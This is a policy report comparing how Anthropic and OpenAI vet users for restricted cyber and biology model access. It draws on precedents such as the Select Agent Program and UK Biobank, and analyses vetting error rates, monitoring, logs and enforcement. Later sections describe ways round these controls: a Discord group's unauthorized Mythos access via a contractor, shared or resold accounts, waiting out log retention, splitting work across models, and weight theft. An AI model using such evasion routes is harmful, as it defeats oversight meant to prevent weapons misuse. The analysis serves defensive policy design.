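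OpenAI also kept some prohibitions for everyone with trusted access, including bans on stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing. It used track record more directly when awarding $10 million in credits, which were for teams that had already proved they could find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical systems.

The company later built separate models for security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber was available by May, and in November Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Both companies have therefore moved toward giving different users different abilities, instead of making one decision about whether someone is trustworthy. Admitting the wrong person does less damage if that person can only confirm flaws.

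### OpenAI's terms for biology

In biology, OpenAI asks for less proof of individual skill and more commitments from the institution. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form covers its mainline models, and organizations that want GPT-Rosalind apply separately. The person who fills in the form must have a verifiable identity and affiliation and be authorized to apply for the organization.

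The research must also fit the institution's mission. The terms list many acceptable uses, including vaccine development, genomics, public health, supervised teaching and investment research on life science companies. The customer may do only what its approved application describes, so OpenAI can enforce the stated purpose. If a hospital is approved to study antibiotic resistance and starts designing toxins, it has broken its contract, whatever its reasons.

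The applicant then confirms on the form that the institution has ways to report misconduct, such as an anonymous whistleblower channel. The applicant also answers questions about controls on insiders, such as regular access reviews, division of sensitive duties and, where appropriate, background checks. One named person must be responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the program. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorized access, misuse or a breach of the terms.

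These conditions address the danger of a trusted employee turning malicious, which checking the institution's credentials wouldn't catch. Colleagues in a laboratory can notice things an AI company can't, such as someone starting to work alone at night or ordering a strain their project doesn't need. A reporting channel lets them pass this on, but it works only if they understand what they are seeing. It would also fail in an organization like Biopreparat, where the people receiving the report would have been running the weapons program.

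The customer also agrees to pay the damages and legal costs if misuse of its access leads someone else to sue OpenAI. Government bodies are exempt where the law prohibits them from agreeing to this. Such an indemnity gives a university's lawyers a reason to ask who will use the model and why, which may achieve more than further promises would. However, it mainly protects OpenAI, and it would be worth very little after a serious epidemic, when the damages could exceed the wealth of any university or company.

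OpenAI can ask for further documents before or after approval, and false information counts as a serious breach of contract. Still, much of this evidence is the institution's description of itself. Anthropic's Red Team tier relies more on records from third parties. One reason may be that the security industry has public catalogs and certificates to check against, while biology has no equivalent of a CVE credit.

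OpenAI has a separate Life Science Research Special Access Program for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. It considers biosafety (preventing accidental infections and leaks), security and the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with making weapons.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

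In September, Anthropic opened the Life Sciences Verification Program for professionals whose work Fable's biology filters still block. Anthropic says the program covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

The program reportedly offers teams either a year of access or a six-month grant for a single high-risk project. The year-long grant depends mostly on who the team are and where they work. For a project grant, a reviewer can ask which germ the experiment involves, what the team wants to change in it, and who will do the work in which building. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's concerns included the location as well as the experiments themselves.

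Limiting how long access lasts also keeps the evidence from getting too old. A postdoctoral researcher who passed a check in 2026 may have moved to another country by 2027, and a laboratory may have a new funder with different aims. But six months is short for biology. A team growing live virus for a vaccine could easily need to renew its access in the middle of the work.

### The programs compared

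The programs differ most in whether a person can apply alone and in how much of the evidence comes from someone other than the applicant.

| Program | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work; for organizations, basic security controls |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Accreditation, CVE credit, certified staff or past tests, depending on the applicant; background checks and company devices |
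| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Permission to test critical systems, a reason the middle tier isn't enough, the strictest controls; review with the US government |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | The team for a yearly grant, the project for a six-month grant |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber (February 2026) | Researchers and teams | Identity and trust; an invitation for the most permissive models |
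| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | A purpose that fits the institution's mission, insider controls, a named responsible person, an indemnity |
| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety, security controls and intended use |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations | Purpose, oversight and security |

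### An unaffiliated researcher with a strong public record

Suppose someone has worked alone for ten years and has public credit for finding 50 serious software flaws. Vendors confirmed and fixed the flaws, so the record is hard to fake. Anthropic would probably approve this person for Defense Access within days, and that tier allows bug bounty work. The researcher could use Mythos to confirm that a flaw is real, but not for more aggressive work such as developing exploits. That work requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals, however good they are.

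A security firm, however, can apply with a single recent CVE credit. Our researcher could therefore register a company, report the next flaw in the company's name and apply again, with no change in skills or intentions. The company would have to meet the rules on devices, networks and background checks, and Anthropic might still reject it.

Requiring an organization is reasonable because colleagues can notice misuse and a company has more to lose than an anonymous hobbyist. But a company with one employee provides very little of either safeguard. The rule would make more sense if it required a second responsible person, who might come from a university, a software foundation or a vendor the researcher had helped. Anthropic could also give well-known individuals the higher tier for one project at a time. OpenAI's invite-only program at least let individual researchers express interest.

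An independent biologist would have a harder time getting access, because OpenAI wants an affiliation, an institutional mission and a named person to watch for insider threats, which someone working alone can't supply. The stricter rule is easier to defend in biology because a vendor can confirm a software flaw, while nobody outside a private laboratory may know what is growing there. But the rule would also exclude a retired virologist who has no laboratory and wants to analyze published genomes at home.

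### A new biotech firm

Suppose four scientists founded a company six months ago to design a treatment for a rare disease. It has a registration number, a bank account and rented laboratory space. It can easily prove its identity, and its purpose is on OpenAI's list of approved uses.

Most of the other evidence is weak. The founders wrote the firm's mission themselves when they registered it, so any project they propose will fit. The firm can name one founder to watch for insider threats, but that person will be watching three friends and, in effect, themselves. It can sign the indemnity, but if something went badly wrong, it would go bankrupt long before it had paid. The same indemnity from a large drug company would be worth much more.

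In cybersecurity, Anthropic requires small testing companies without stronger credentials to have existed for at least a year. A similar rule in biology would keep out some front companies, though a patient government could register one early. It would also make a real startup wait a year for access, and the startup might run out of money in that time.

A reviewer assessing a firm with little history would do better to look at its founders and its project. The founders may have published for years at universities that can confirm their work. Investors may have examined the science, and the owner of the laboratory may have its own safety committee. Anthropic's six-month project grant seems to suit such a firm best among the existing arrangements, because a reviewer can judge one plan in detail without having to trust the company in general. A yearly grant could follow once the firm had some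 history.

### A university laboratory without a recognized biosafety regulator

The last case is a respected 80-year-old public university that studies a viral disease common in its region. Its country has no biosafety regulator that foreign institutions recognize. The university does well on identity, affiliation and track record, and its purpose is easy to believe because its patients have the disease.

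The country's lack of a regulator is only weak evidence about this laboratory, but it means no outside authority has confirmed how the staff store and handle dangerous germs. OpenAI considers biosafety controls for its special access program, so the university would need to show them some other way. An inspection by a foreign funder, records from a partner laboratory abroad or a visit from independent experts could help. If the scientists only wanted to analyze data on a computer, the safety of their freezers would matter less, but what they planned to design would still matter.

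Legal accountability is another weak point. A public university may count as a government body and be unable to sign the indemnity. Even if it signed, an American company might spend years trying to enforce the contract in a foreign court. These problems arise only if the developer serves the country at all.

In one case that alarmed Anthropic, a researcher with a credible institutional background spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. That work could help scientists recognize a natural pandemic strain early, or help someone create an artificial one. The researcher connected from a region Anthropic doesn't serve, through servers in the United States, using a private email service and an automatically generated username.

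The university in this example is applying under its own name and offering to answer questions. This gives the reviewer people to interview, a building to visit and a project to examine, which is considerably more than Anthropic had in the bird flu case. It doesn't prove that the university's intentions are good, since a state program could apply just as openly. But rejecting the university only because its country has no regulator would ignore this evidence.

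## How often vetting errs

Vetting can fail by admitting someone who then misuses the access, or by refusing someone who would have used it well. If the gatekeeper turns away the university laboratory without a recognized regulator and the laboratory is honest, its patients lose the benefit of some research. Admitting the laboratory when it belongs to a weapons program could do far more harm, and it might be years before anyone noticed.

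Stricter rules let in fewer malicious applicants but turn away more legitimate ones. Asking for a second reference will stop some impostors, but also an honest scientist whose old supervisor has died. A gatekeeper therefore has to decide how many legitimate people it is willing to refuse to stop one malicious one. To decide sensibly, it needs at least a rough idea of how often it makes each mistake.

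### Why the error rates are hard to measure

Most people who apply to use a model for vaccine research presumably want to do vaccine research. If one applicant in a thousand means harm, a program that admitted 200 people without checking them would still have an 82% chance of admitting nobody malicious. It could then report a year without misuse, and outsiders might wrongly attribute that to vetting.

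A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* cases, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. For 200 users without an incident, that limit is 1.5%, or 15 malicious users per thousand, so a clean record in a small program can't rule out an alarming rate.

Misuse also can't be counted until someone discovers it. An approved user who saves an exploit and waits a year to use it looks like any other customer in the meantime. Refused applicants never use the model, so their records don't show whether they would have used it for sabotage or vaccine research.

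A gatekeeper could estimate how often it wrongly refuses people by having a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of refusals and count how many look mistaken. To estimate how often it wrongly approves people, it could have testers apply with invented credentials. American congressional investigators did something similar in 2007, when they obtained a license for radioactive materials in the name of a company that existed only on paper. Such a test measures how well vetting catches the testers' fake applications, but a foreign intelligence service might produce more convincing ones.

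### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 are malicious, and vetting admits 95% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. That would be a good result against people who are trying to deceive the reviewers.

| | Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,990 | about 9,490 | about 500 |
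| Malicious | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The gatekeeper refuses about 55 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops, so about 98% of the people it refuses are legitimate. The checks are fairly accurate, but there are 999 legitimate applicants for every malicious one, so even a small error rate produces many wrongful refusals.

The share of approved users who are malicious depends on three quantities. If *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *a* the chance of admitting a malicious applicant and *b* the chance of admitting a legitimate one, then:

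share of approved users who are malicious = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If *p* is 0.001, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.95, the malicious share of approved users is about 0.000105, or 1 in 9,500. The share among applicants is 1 in 1,000, so an approved user is nearly ten times less likely to be malicious than an applicant.

Making a rule stricter can turn away far more legitimate applicants for each additional malicious one stopped than the average of 55 suggests. A looser rule that admitted 99% of legitimate applicants and 20% of malicious ones would refuse about 100 legitimate people and stop eight malicious ones. The stricter rule stops one more but refuses 400 more legitimate people. That could be a good exchange if the ninth person would have started an epidemic, but a poor one if the program only lets people confirm software flaws.

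The calculation also assumes that each person applies once. If a malicious applicant could try again under a new identity, with an independent 10% chance each time, seven attempts would give them a better than even chance of getting in. A gatekeeper that can't recognize returning applicants is therefore much less strict than it appears from its rules.

### Approving whole organizations

Even if only one approved user in 9,500 is malicious, the gatekeeper has to consider the chance that the whole group includes at least one. If *s* is the share of approved users who are malicious and *n* is the number of approved users, that chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. With a share of one in 9,500, it is about 2% for 200 users and about 65% for 10,000.

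A program that admits organizations reaches 10,000 people quickly, since 50 companies with 200 users each would be enough. The 65% figure applies only if someone has vetted every user as carefully as in the example, and some programs leave the vetting of most staff to the employer. If those employees were no more trustworthy than the original applicants, a single company with 200 of them would have an 18% chance of including at least one malicious person.

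Employees may well be safer than that. They joined the company for a job and mostly didn't go looking for a dangerous model, and the employer has interviewed them and watched them work. But malicious people may also cluster. A front company could have 200 employees who all work for the same government, and the formula would then badly understate the danger because it treats users as independent.

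### The Select Agent Program

For more than 20 years, the United States has vetted people who handle dangerous germs and poisons. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that keep these "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved individuals.

Each individual has to pass a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by the FBI that is valid for three years. Its purpose, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, is to keep the agents from "individuals who might intend to misuse them". But the FBI can't look up an intention, so it looks for grounds that Congress has written into law:

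- The law bars people who are under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison or have been convicted of one, as well as fugitives and users of illegal drugs.
- It bars people who are in the country unlawfully, and nationals of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism unless they are permanent residents.
- It bars anyone with a dishonorable discharge from the military, anyone whom an authority has declared mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution, and anyone acting for a terrorist organization.

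The Federal Select Agent Program denies access to very few people. It denied 16 in 2022, when it had 8,516 active assessments, and 17 in 2023, when it had 8,599. In 2024 it denied 18 and granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, so about 1 in 235 decisions was a denial. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, which is weak evidence of intent to spread disease.

A refusal rate of 0.4% is about a twelfth of the rate in the invented example. It could mean that the check wrongly refuses very few people, or that it is too shallow to catch many dangerous ones. The grounds for refusal are public, so people who would fail probably don't apply, and laboratories presumably avoid hiring them. That deterrence may be the check's main benefit, but the refusal rate doesn't measure it.

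The figures also leave out people who had to wait. The program began in 2003, and that November the FBI had 3,855 assessments pending, though it cut that number to about 400 by the following June. Institutions can wait much longer. Two of the applications still open at the start of 2024 dated from 2019. The program approved one in 2024, and the other applicant withdrew. A scientist who waits five years for permission has lost nearly as much as one who is refused, though some of these laboratories may not have been ready for inspection.

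The program's safety record is good. In 2024 it received no reports of theft, and none of the 273 reported releases, which include workers' exposures in the laboratory, made anyone ill. Vetting is only part of the reason. Inspectors made 196 visits that year, laboratories need permission to send an agent to anyone else, and the program reported 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation. A gatekeeper that copied only the records check, the cheapest part of the system, would lack these other safeguards.

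### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The most serious known case involving a vetted scientist began before these checks existed. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

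Ivins would have done very well on an application form, because he had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades, had a security clearance and had published in his field. He also helped the FBI examine the material from the letters. He had no criminal conviction, so the records check introduced in 2003 would probably not have stopped him, and he was still working at the institute in 2008. His expertise was the reason to give him anthrax, and according to the FBI it also enabled him to carry out the attack.

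Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had linked genetic variants in the spores to a flask in his care. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work in 2011. It found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Other people also had access to the flask or to samples from it. The FBI replied that its case had never rested on science alone and pointed to other evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory.

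Twenty-five years after the letters, people can still dispute whether the Army admitted the wrong person. If one of the most expensive investigations in the FBI's history couldn't settle that, an AI company reviewing a suspicious account probably won't always be able to determine whether it admitted the wrong person either.

The FBI also made the opposite error in this investigation. For years it focused on Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. The Justice Department cleared him after the government had agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

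In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts, given a court's permission to study Ivins's medical records, concluded that his history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance and that the Army could have discovered it. The panel may be right about Ivins, but a great many scientists have had psychiatric treatment and never harmed anyone. A rule that excluded them all would refuse far more honest people than the 55 per malicious applicant in the example. It would also give troubled employees a reason to avoid seeing a doctor.

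Since 2012, the government has instead required only laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. In 2024 this applied to 119 of the 230 registered institutions. Continuing assessment depends on colleagues who see the person every day.

### Genetic data and dbGaP

Two large collections of medical data provide evidence about vetting on a larger scale. One is dbGaP, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database that links people's genes to their health and other traits. A senior researcher asks for particular datasets and describes the planned study, and an official at the researcher's institution signs the request. An NIH committee then checks whether the study fits what the participants consented to. Approval lasts a year and covers only the stated use.

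This process can go wrong even with a genuine academic. A tenured professor at Cleveland State University obtained genetic data through dbGaP and used it for work on race and intelligence. NIH found that he had broken its rules and suspended his access, and the university dismissed him in 2022. His university had signed off on his request, and the committee had judged the study he described but could not monitor what he did with the data.

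In April 2025 NIH barred researchers in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from dbGaP and similar databases. Like the export directive that took Fable offline, this rule is easy to apply and involves no assessment of individuals. It almost certainly excludes many legitimate scientists, while anyone with a collaborator in an allowed country may still be able to get the data.

### UK Biobank

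UK Biobank, a charity, holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it, according to Rocher and Morley's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (2026).

UK Biobank vets researchers much as the AI programs do. It requires an institution to show a track record of legitimate health research and to operate from a country that isn't under UK, US or EU sanctions (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff check the background of each researcher, who must belong to a recognized organization. The institution describes its project and signs a contract that forbids it to share or sell the data. It must confirm every year that it is complying, and staff later compare its publications with the approved plan.

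On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 related listings. Most offered summaries that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, without names or addresses. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

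In two of the three cases, the hospital responsible said that UK Biobank had never vetted the seller. A postgraduate at one hospital had logged in with a colleague's credentials, and a temporary employee at another had used a registered researcher's account. The charity may have been right to trust the researchers it approved, but other people could use their accounts.

The third case may contain both errors. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the listing to a project involving two hospitals and banned both hospitals. The dataset turned out to belong to a different project at another institution, and by June nobody could explain how the screenshot had ended up in the listing. UK Biobank said it might reconsider the ban when its investigation ended. It also acknowledged that it was relying heavily on the hospitals' accounts, which it had little opportunity to verify.

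Three known cases among the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank contacted afterwards would be about 1 in 9,500, by coincidence the same as in the invented example. The true number could be higher, because this includes only what an informant happened to report. An independent expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about the listings without the tip, because none of its own monitoring had picked them up.

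Carelessness was more common than theft. Journals often ask scientists to publish their computer code, and some researchers uploaded volunteers' data along with it. UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal notices to get such files removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. About 700 institutions had also failed to confirm that they had deleted data after their contracts ended. Vetting for bad intentions does not catch careless but honest people, and a count of malicious users alone would omit them.

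An earlier case is harder to classify. *'Race science' group obtained vast cache of UK health data, footage suggests* (Burgis, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) described undercover recordings of people who claimed to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank had already blacklisted some of them as "not bona fide" researchers. If their claim was true, UK Biobank had correctly refused them, but they had got around its vetting. *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (Digital Health, 2024) reported that UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said an investigation had found no evidence that unapproved researchers had the data.

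The response to the 2026 listings then caused the opposite error. Because of misuse at a handful of hospitals, more than 20,000 researchers lost access for over half a year. At the government's request, UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone on April 23. Researchers lost analyses that were still running, and some complained of missed thesis deadlines. The charity first expected to reopen in early May. It extended every project by six months to make up for the closure and stopped taking new applications, which it hoped to resume in late 2026 (UK Biobank, *Re-opening the UKB-RAP*). In December the University of Manchester was advertising a briefing on the staged reopening (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

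Some politicians wanted to go further and ban sharing the data with China. Lord Bethell, a former health minister, called it "totally nuts" to send so much data there (Quinn, *Ban sharing medical data with China, ministers told*). About one in five successful applications had come from China, so a ban would have cut off many scientists, apparently including the one who raised the alarm. UK Biobank instead plans to review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions more thoroughly, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

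### Which lessons apply to AI models

The shared accounts at the Chinese hospitals are the closest precedent, because people also log in to use a restricted model. Both data collections show that a genuine institution can have careless or dishonest people in it. The long closure of UK Biobank suggests that a gatekeeper should plan in advance how to suspend a bad user's account or institution without shutting out everyone else.

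The precedents are less helpful for judging how much damage an error would do. A select agent approval covers particular germs, rooms and work. In 2024 laboratories obtained 551 changes to their descriptions of approved work, and the program had to review each one. Someone using a general AI model can move to a different subject by typing another sentence. Özcan and colleagues cite a broad expert consensus that future models will probably help people of average expertise with threats ranging from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI limit the range of subjects each approval covers by running separate programs for biology and security, but even within biology a model can help with far more than one germ.

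The harm from misusing Biobank data is narrower still. Someone could sell the data, publish it or try to identify the volunteers, which would seriously violate their privacy. UK Biobank knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their cooperation. By contrast, a model that helped one approved user design a virus could harm people with no connection to the program. A rate of misuse that is tolerable for a medical database might therefore be far too high for such a model.

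AI programs may also attract a larger share of malicious applicants. To get anthrax legally, a person generally has to find a job in a registered laboratory, move there and work among colleagues. Applying for access to a model can take an afternoon from anywhere the developer offers the service, so a malicious person risks little by trying. The Select Agent Program's low refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what an AI company should expect.

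The Select Agent Program is also smaller, monitoring fewer than 9,000 people, whereas Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of people and organizations to need tools like its own. If the invented example were right and 200,000 people had approval, about 21 of them would be malicious. Halving the error rate would still leave about ten, and the harm they did would depend on what they could do with the model before anyone noticed.

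## Whether the restriction can be enforced

If vetting always lets in a few of the wrong people, the damage they do depends on what happens after approval. A developer can control how approved users log in, monitor what they do and close their accounts. These controls work well against some kinds of misuse but barely work against others.

### Credentials and seats

When Anthropic approves a company for its cyber program, most of the staff still can't use Mythos. On the enterprise and developer plans, an administrator must first assign the program to a role or to a workspace, a separate area with its own members. Anthropic doesn't allow this for the default workspace, so a company can't accidentally give everyone access.

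The two upper tiers allow 75 and 25 users. In the developer console, every administrator counts toward the limit, including those who never use the model. If a company exceeds its limit, software automatically suspends the special access for all its workspaces until the company is back within the limit.

A small team is less likely to include a malicious person. If one user in 9,500 were malicious (an invented rate), a team of 75 would have a 0.8% chance of including at least one. But a thousand such teams would include about eight, so a limit on each organization does little to limit the program as a whole. The cap also doesn't limit how much work each person does with the model, since one person can run many AI agents at once.

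Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. Under the seven-day rule, a key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average. Anthropic recommends going further and having each program prove where it is running to get a temporary pass, so that there is no long-lived password to steal.

None of this prevents an approved person from letting a colleague use their login, as happened with UK Biobank's data. The developer would see plausible work from the right account and device.

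### Logs and monitoring

Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days by default. It needs the records because a filter that sees one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organizations, one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A request to sort a list of logins looks like routine office work unless the reviewer can see where the logins came from.

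Stolen keys cause the same problem. A thief's requests can each look ordinary, but a change from the customer's usual behavior reveals the theft.

Monitoring happens in two stages. Classifiers check requests and answers as they pass, and other systems review the stored records later. Anthropic was already doing both in May 2025, when it used more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. The later check can take more time and consider more context, but by then the user already has the answer.

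People at Anthropic can review anything the automated systems flag in the cyber program. The company requires this by default. Amazon's Bedrock service didn't support human review in October, so most customers who reach Claude through Bedrock couldn't join the program then.

Nobody has shown that 30 days is the right length of time to keep records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued only for keeping data for a meaningful length of time. A patient attacker could wait until the records of early steps are deleted before taking the next one. Keeping the records for a year would make this harder but would also expose a year of confidential work to theft.

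Reviewers also can't know from a log what a user intends. Anthropic had 30 days of activity to review but couldn't tell whether the people behind about 35 worrying biology research efforts meant harm, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Anthropic Says It Blocked Attempts to Use AI for Bioweapon Research* (2026).

### Checking use against a declared purpose

In August 2026, Anthropic still had Fable block professional questions about biology and drug development while it worked with the US government on a program for life scientists. The Life Sciences Verification Program that followed reportedly relies less on blocking single requests and more on comparing a team's pattern of use with its declared purpose. If the two don't match, Anthropic notifies the administrator at the team's institution.

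A reviewer can often tell from a log whether a team is doing the work it said it would do, so the review doesn't have to judge whether the user means harm, which nobody can tell from a log. Suppose a group has approval to develop a dengue vaccine. A real-time filter might block its requests dozens of times. A reviewer who knows about the project can allow those requests and still notice if the group spends a week on bird flu.

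The administrator can also find out things that Anthropic can't, such as whether the group has started a new collaboration or a student was helping a friend with a thesis. A phone call within the university could settle the matter without anyone losing access.

Honest research often changes direction, so some flags for work outside the declared purpose will be false, and a busy administrator may start to dismiss them. Misuse that stays within the declared purpose is harder to catch. If a team says it is studying how a virus escapes immunity and does so, its use will match its declaration even if it plans to misuse the results. A careful user could also use Claude only for the innocent parts of a project and an open-weight model for the rest, so Anthropic's records would show nothing suspicious.

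The method also depends on the administrator being honest. In a state weapons program, sending the administrator a flag would warn the program that Anthropic had noticed something. Anthropic would need to keep the ability to act without telling the institution first, at least in the worst cases.

Reviewing an answer after the model has given it can't take it back. That may be tolerable if a project needs months of help, since Anthropic could end the help partway through. But if one answer would be enough to do serious harm, review is a poor substitute for blocking the answer.

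### Privacy and trade secrets

Many regulated companies had wanted zero data retention, under which Anthropic analyzes each prompt and response and then discards it. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 in June, and some large customers then couldn't use them. Help Net Security explains that these companies understood the security argument, but giving Anthropic their data would have meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Some also had rules about who could see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's staff, unlike some of the companies' own employees, were not cleared to read them.

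Drug companies have a further reason to object, because the AI developer storing their questions may also be a competitor. A month of a chemist's questions can reveal which disease a drug company is working on, which molecules failed and what it plans to try next. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) says that Anthropic has started its own drug discovery programs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

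Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. That answers only part of the objection, because someone could still learn a competitor's plans by reading the logs. Customers have to trust that Anthropic keeps its safety reviewers apart from its drug researchers, and they have no easy way to check.

Most customers disliked having an outsider do the monitoring. The objection is weaker against monitoring itself, because a drug company has its own reasons to want to know if somebody is using its account to design toxins.

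### Keeping the data on the customer's own systems

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) and opened as a public beta on November 23. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The head of a group that represents large banks said one question they had to settle was "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

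Under the new system, prompts and responses go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this material for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or signs of a stolen key. If they find one, they create a report called a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the suspicious transcripts, but none of their text.

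Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team then opens the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic gets information about the case but never the conversation. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stays inside its systems.

Leaving the investigation to the customer works well when, for example, a bank has a dishonest employee. The bank's security team knows what the employee's job is, can read everything and has a strong reason to stop the misuse. It works much less well when the customer itself is dishonest, because the people investigating the misuse would be the people responsible for it. They could dismiss the case as a false alarm, and Anthropic couldn't read the transcripts to check. Anthropic could still close the account if similar cases kept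 occurring.

Customers also need staff to handle alerts. A large bank has people on duty for this, but a small laboratory may have only one technician, who has other duties too. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the rolling window is, so outsiders can't judge how easily an attacker could avoid detection by working slowly.

Until the new system is ready, some customers have less monitoring than Anthropic considers necessary. An early version of the cyber program's application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero data retention. Anthropic later let eligible customers who already had zero data retention keep it, even for Mythos 5.2. Filters still check each of their requests, but nobody can review the past month's requests together. Anthropic may have good reasons to trust these customers, but the exemption leaves a gap in monitoring. After Anthropic banned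 the people behind the chikungunya request, they repeatedly tried to regain access to Claude through services that retained no data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*.

### Reporting misuse and losing access

OpenAI relies on its biology customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. That deadline is short enough that OpenAI could close a stolen account before the thief had finished using it.

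But the time limit for reporting starts only when the customer suspects something, and the terms give the customer some reason not to look closely. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the customer could also owe a large sum under the indemnity. A university that reports a graduate student could lose the model for all its laboratories. Customers would probably report more if OpenAI promised to treat prompt reports leniently and normally suspend only the account involved.

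Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, allows the company to warn a user, slow their requests or limit their access before it suspends or closes the account. These milder penalties are useful when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in most of the biology cases. They are less suitable when someone may be close to making a weapon, because a warning gives that person a reason to move their work elsewhere.

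OpenAI reportedly withdrew access from some researchers in August 2026. Closing accounts shows that a company can act after approval, but not how well its monitoring works. The researchers may have misused the model, or a classifier may have wrongly flagged legitimate work. Determining which happened requires the reasons for each decision and a way to appeal it.

### The unauthorized access to Mythos

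The best-known failure began on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. A small group that communicated through a private channel on the chat service Discord bypassed the list of approved organizations and gained access to Claude Mythos Preview that day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped the group gain access. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. Both problems arose at outside companies, and vetting the users of Mythos would have caught neither.

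Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems.

The group seems to have done little harm, but that was its own choice, since two weeks with Mythos Preview is enough time to write many exploits. The case also gives little reason to think monitoring works. The group used one of the most closely restricted models in the world for days, and in its public statement Anthropic referred to a report of the access rather than to anything its own systems had detected, though it may have known more than it said.

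Still, the model was running on servers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so someone could shut the group out.

### Other routes around the list

Sharing an account is the simplest way around the restriction. One approved person lends a login, or a business buys access and resells it. The platform behind the chikungunya request used unofficial resellers and sent its traffic through the United States to hide where its customers were. Identity checks make resale riskier for the seller, and a sudden mix of unrelated topics in one account can reveal that it is being resold. Someone who shares a login with a colleague in the same field is much harder to spot.

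Stolen weights would be the worst loss, because nobody could take them back. Approved users never receive them, so a thief would have to break into the developer or the cloud company that runs the model, or recruit someone who works there. Anthropic introduced a security standard in May 2025 alongside its stricter rules for deployment. One useful defense is to limit how fast data can leave the servers, because the files are so large that copying them would then take long enough for someone to notice. This protects better against criminals than against a government that has placed an agent among the engineers.

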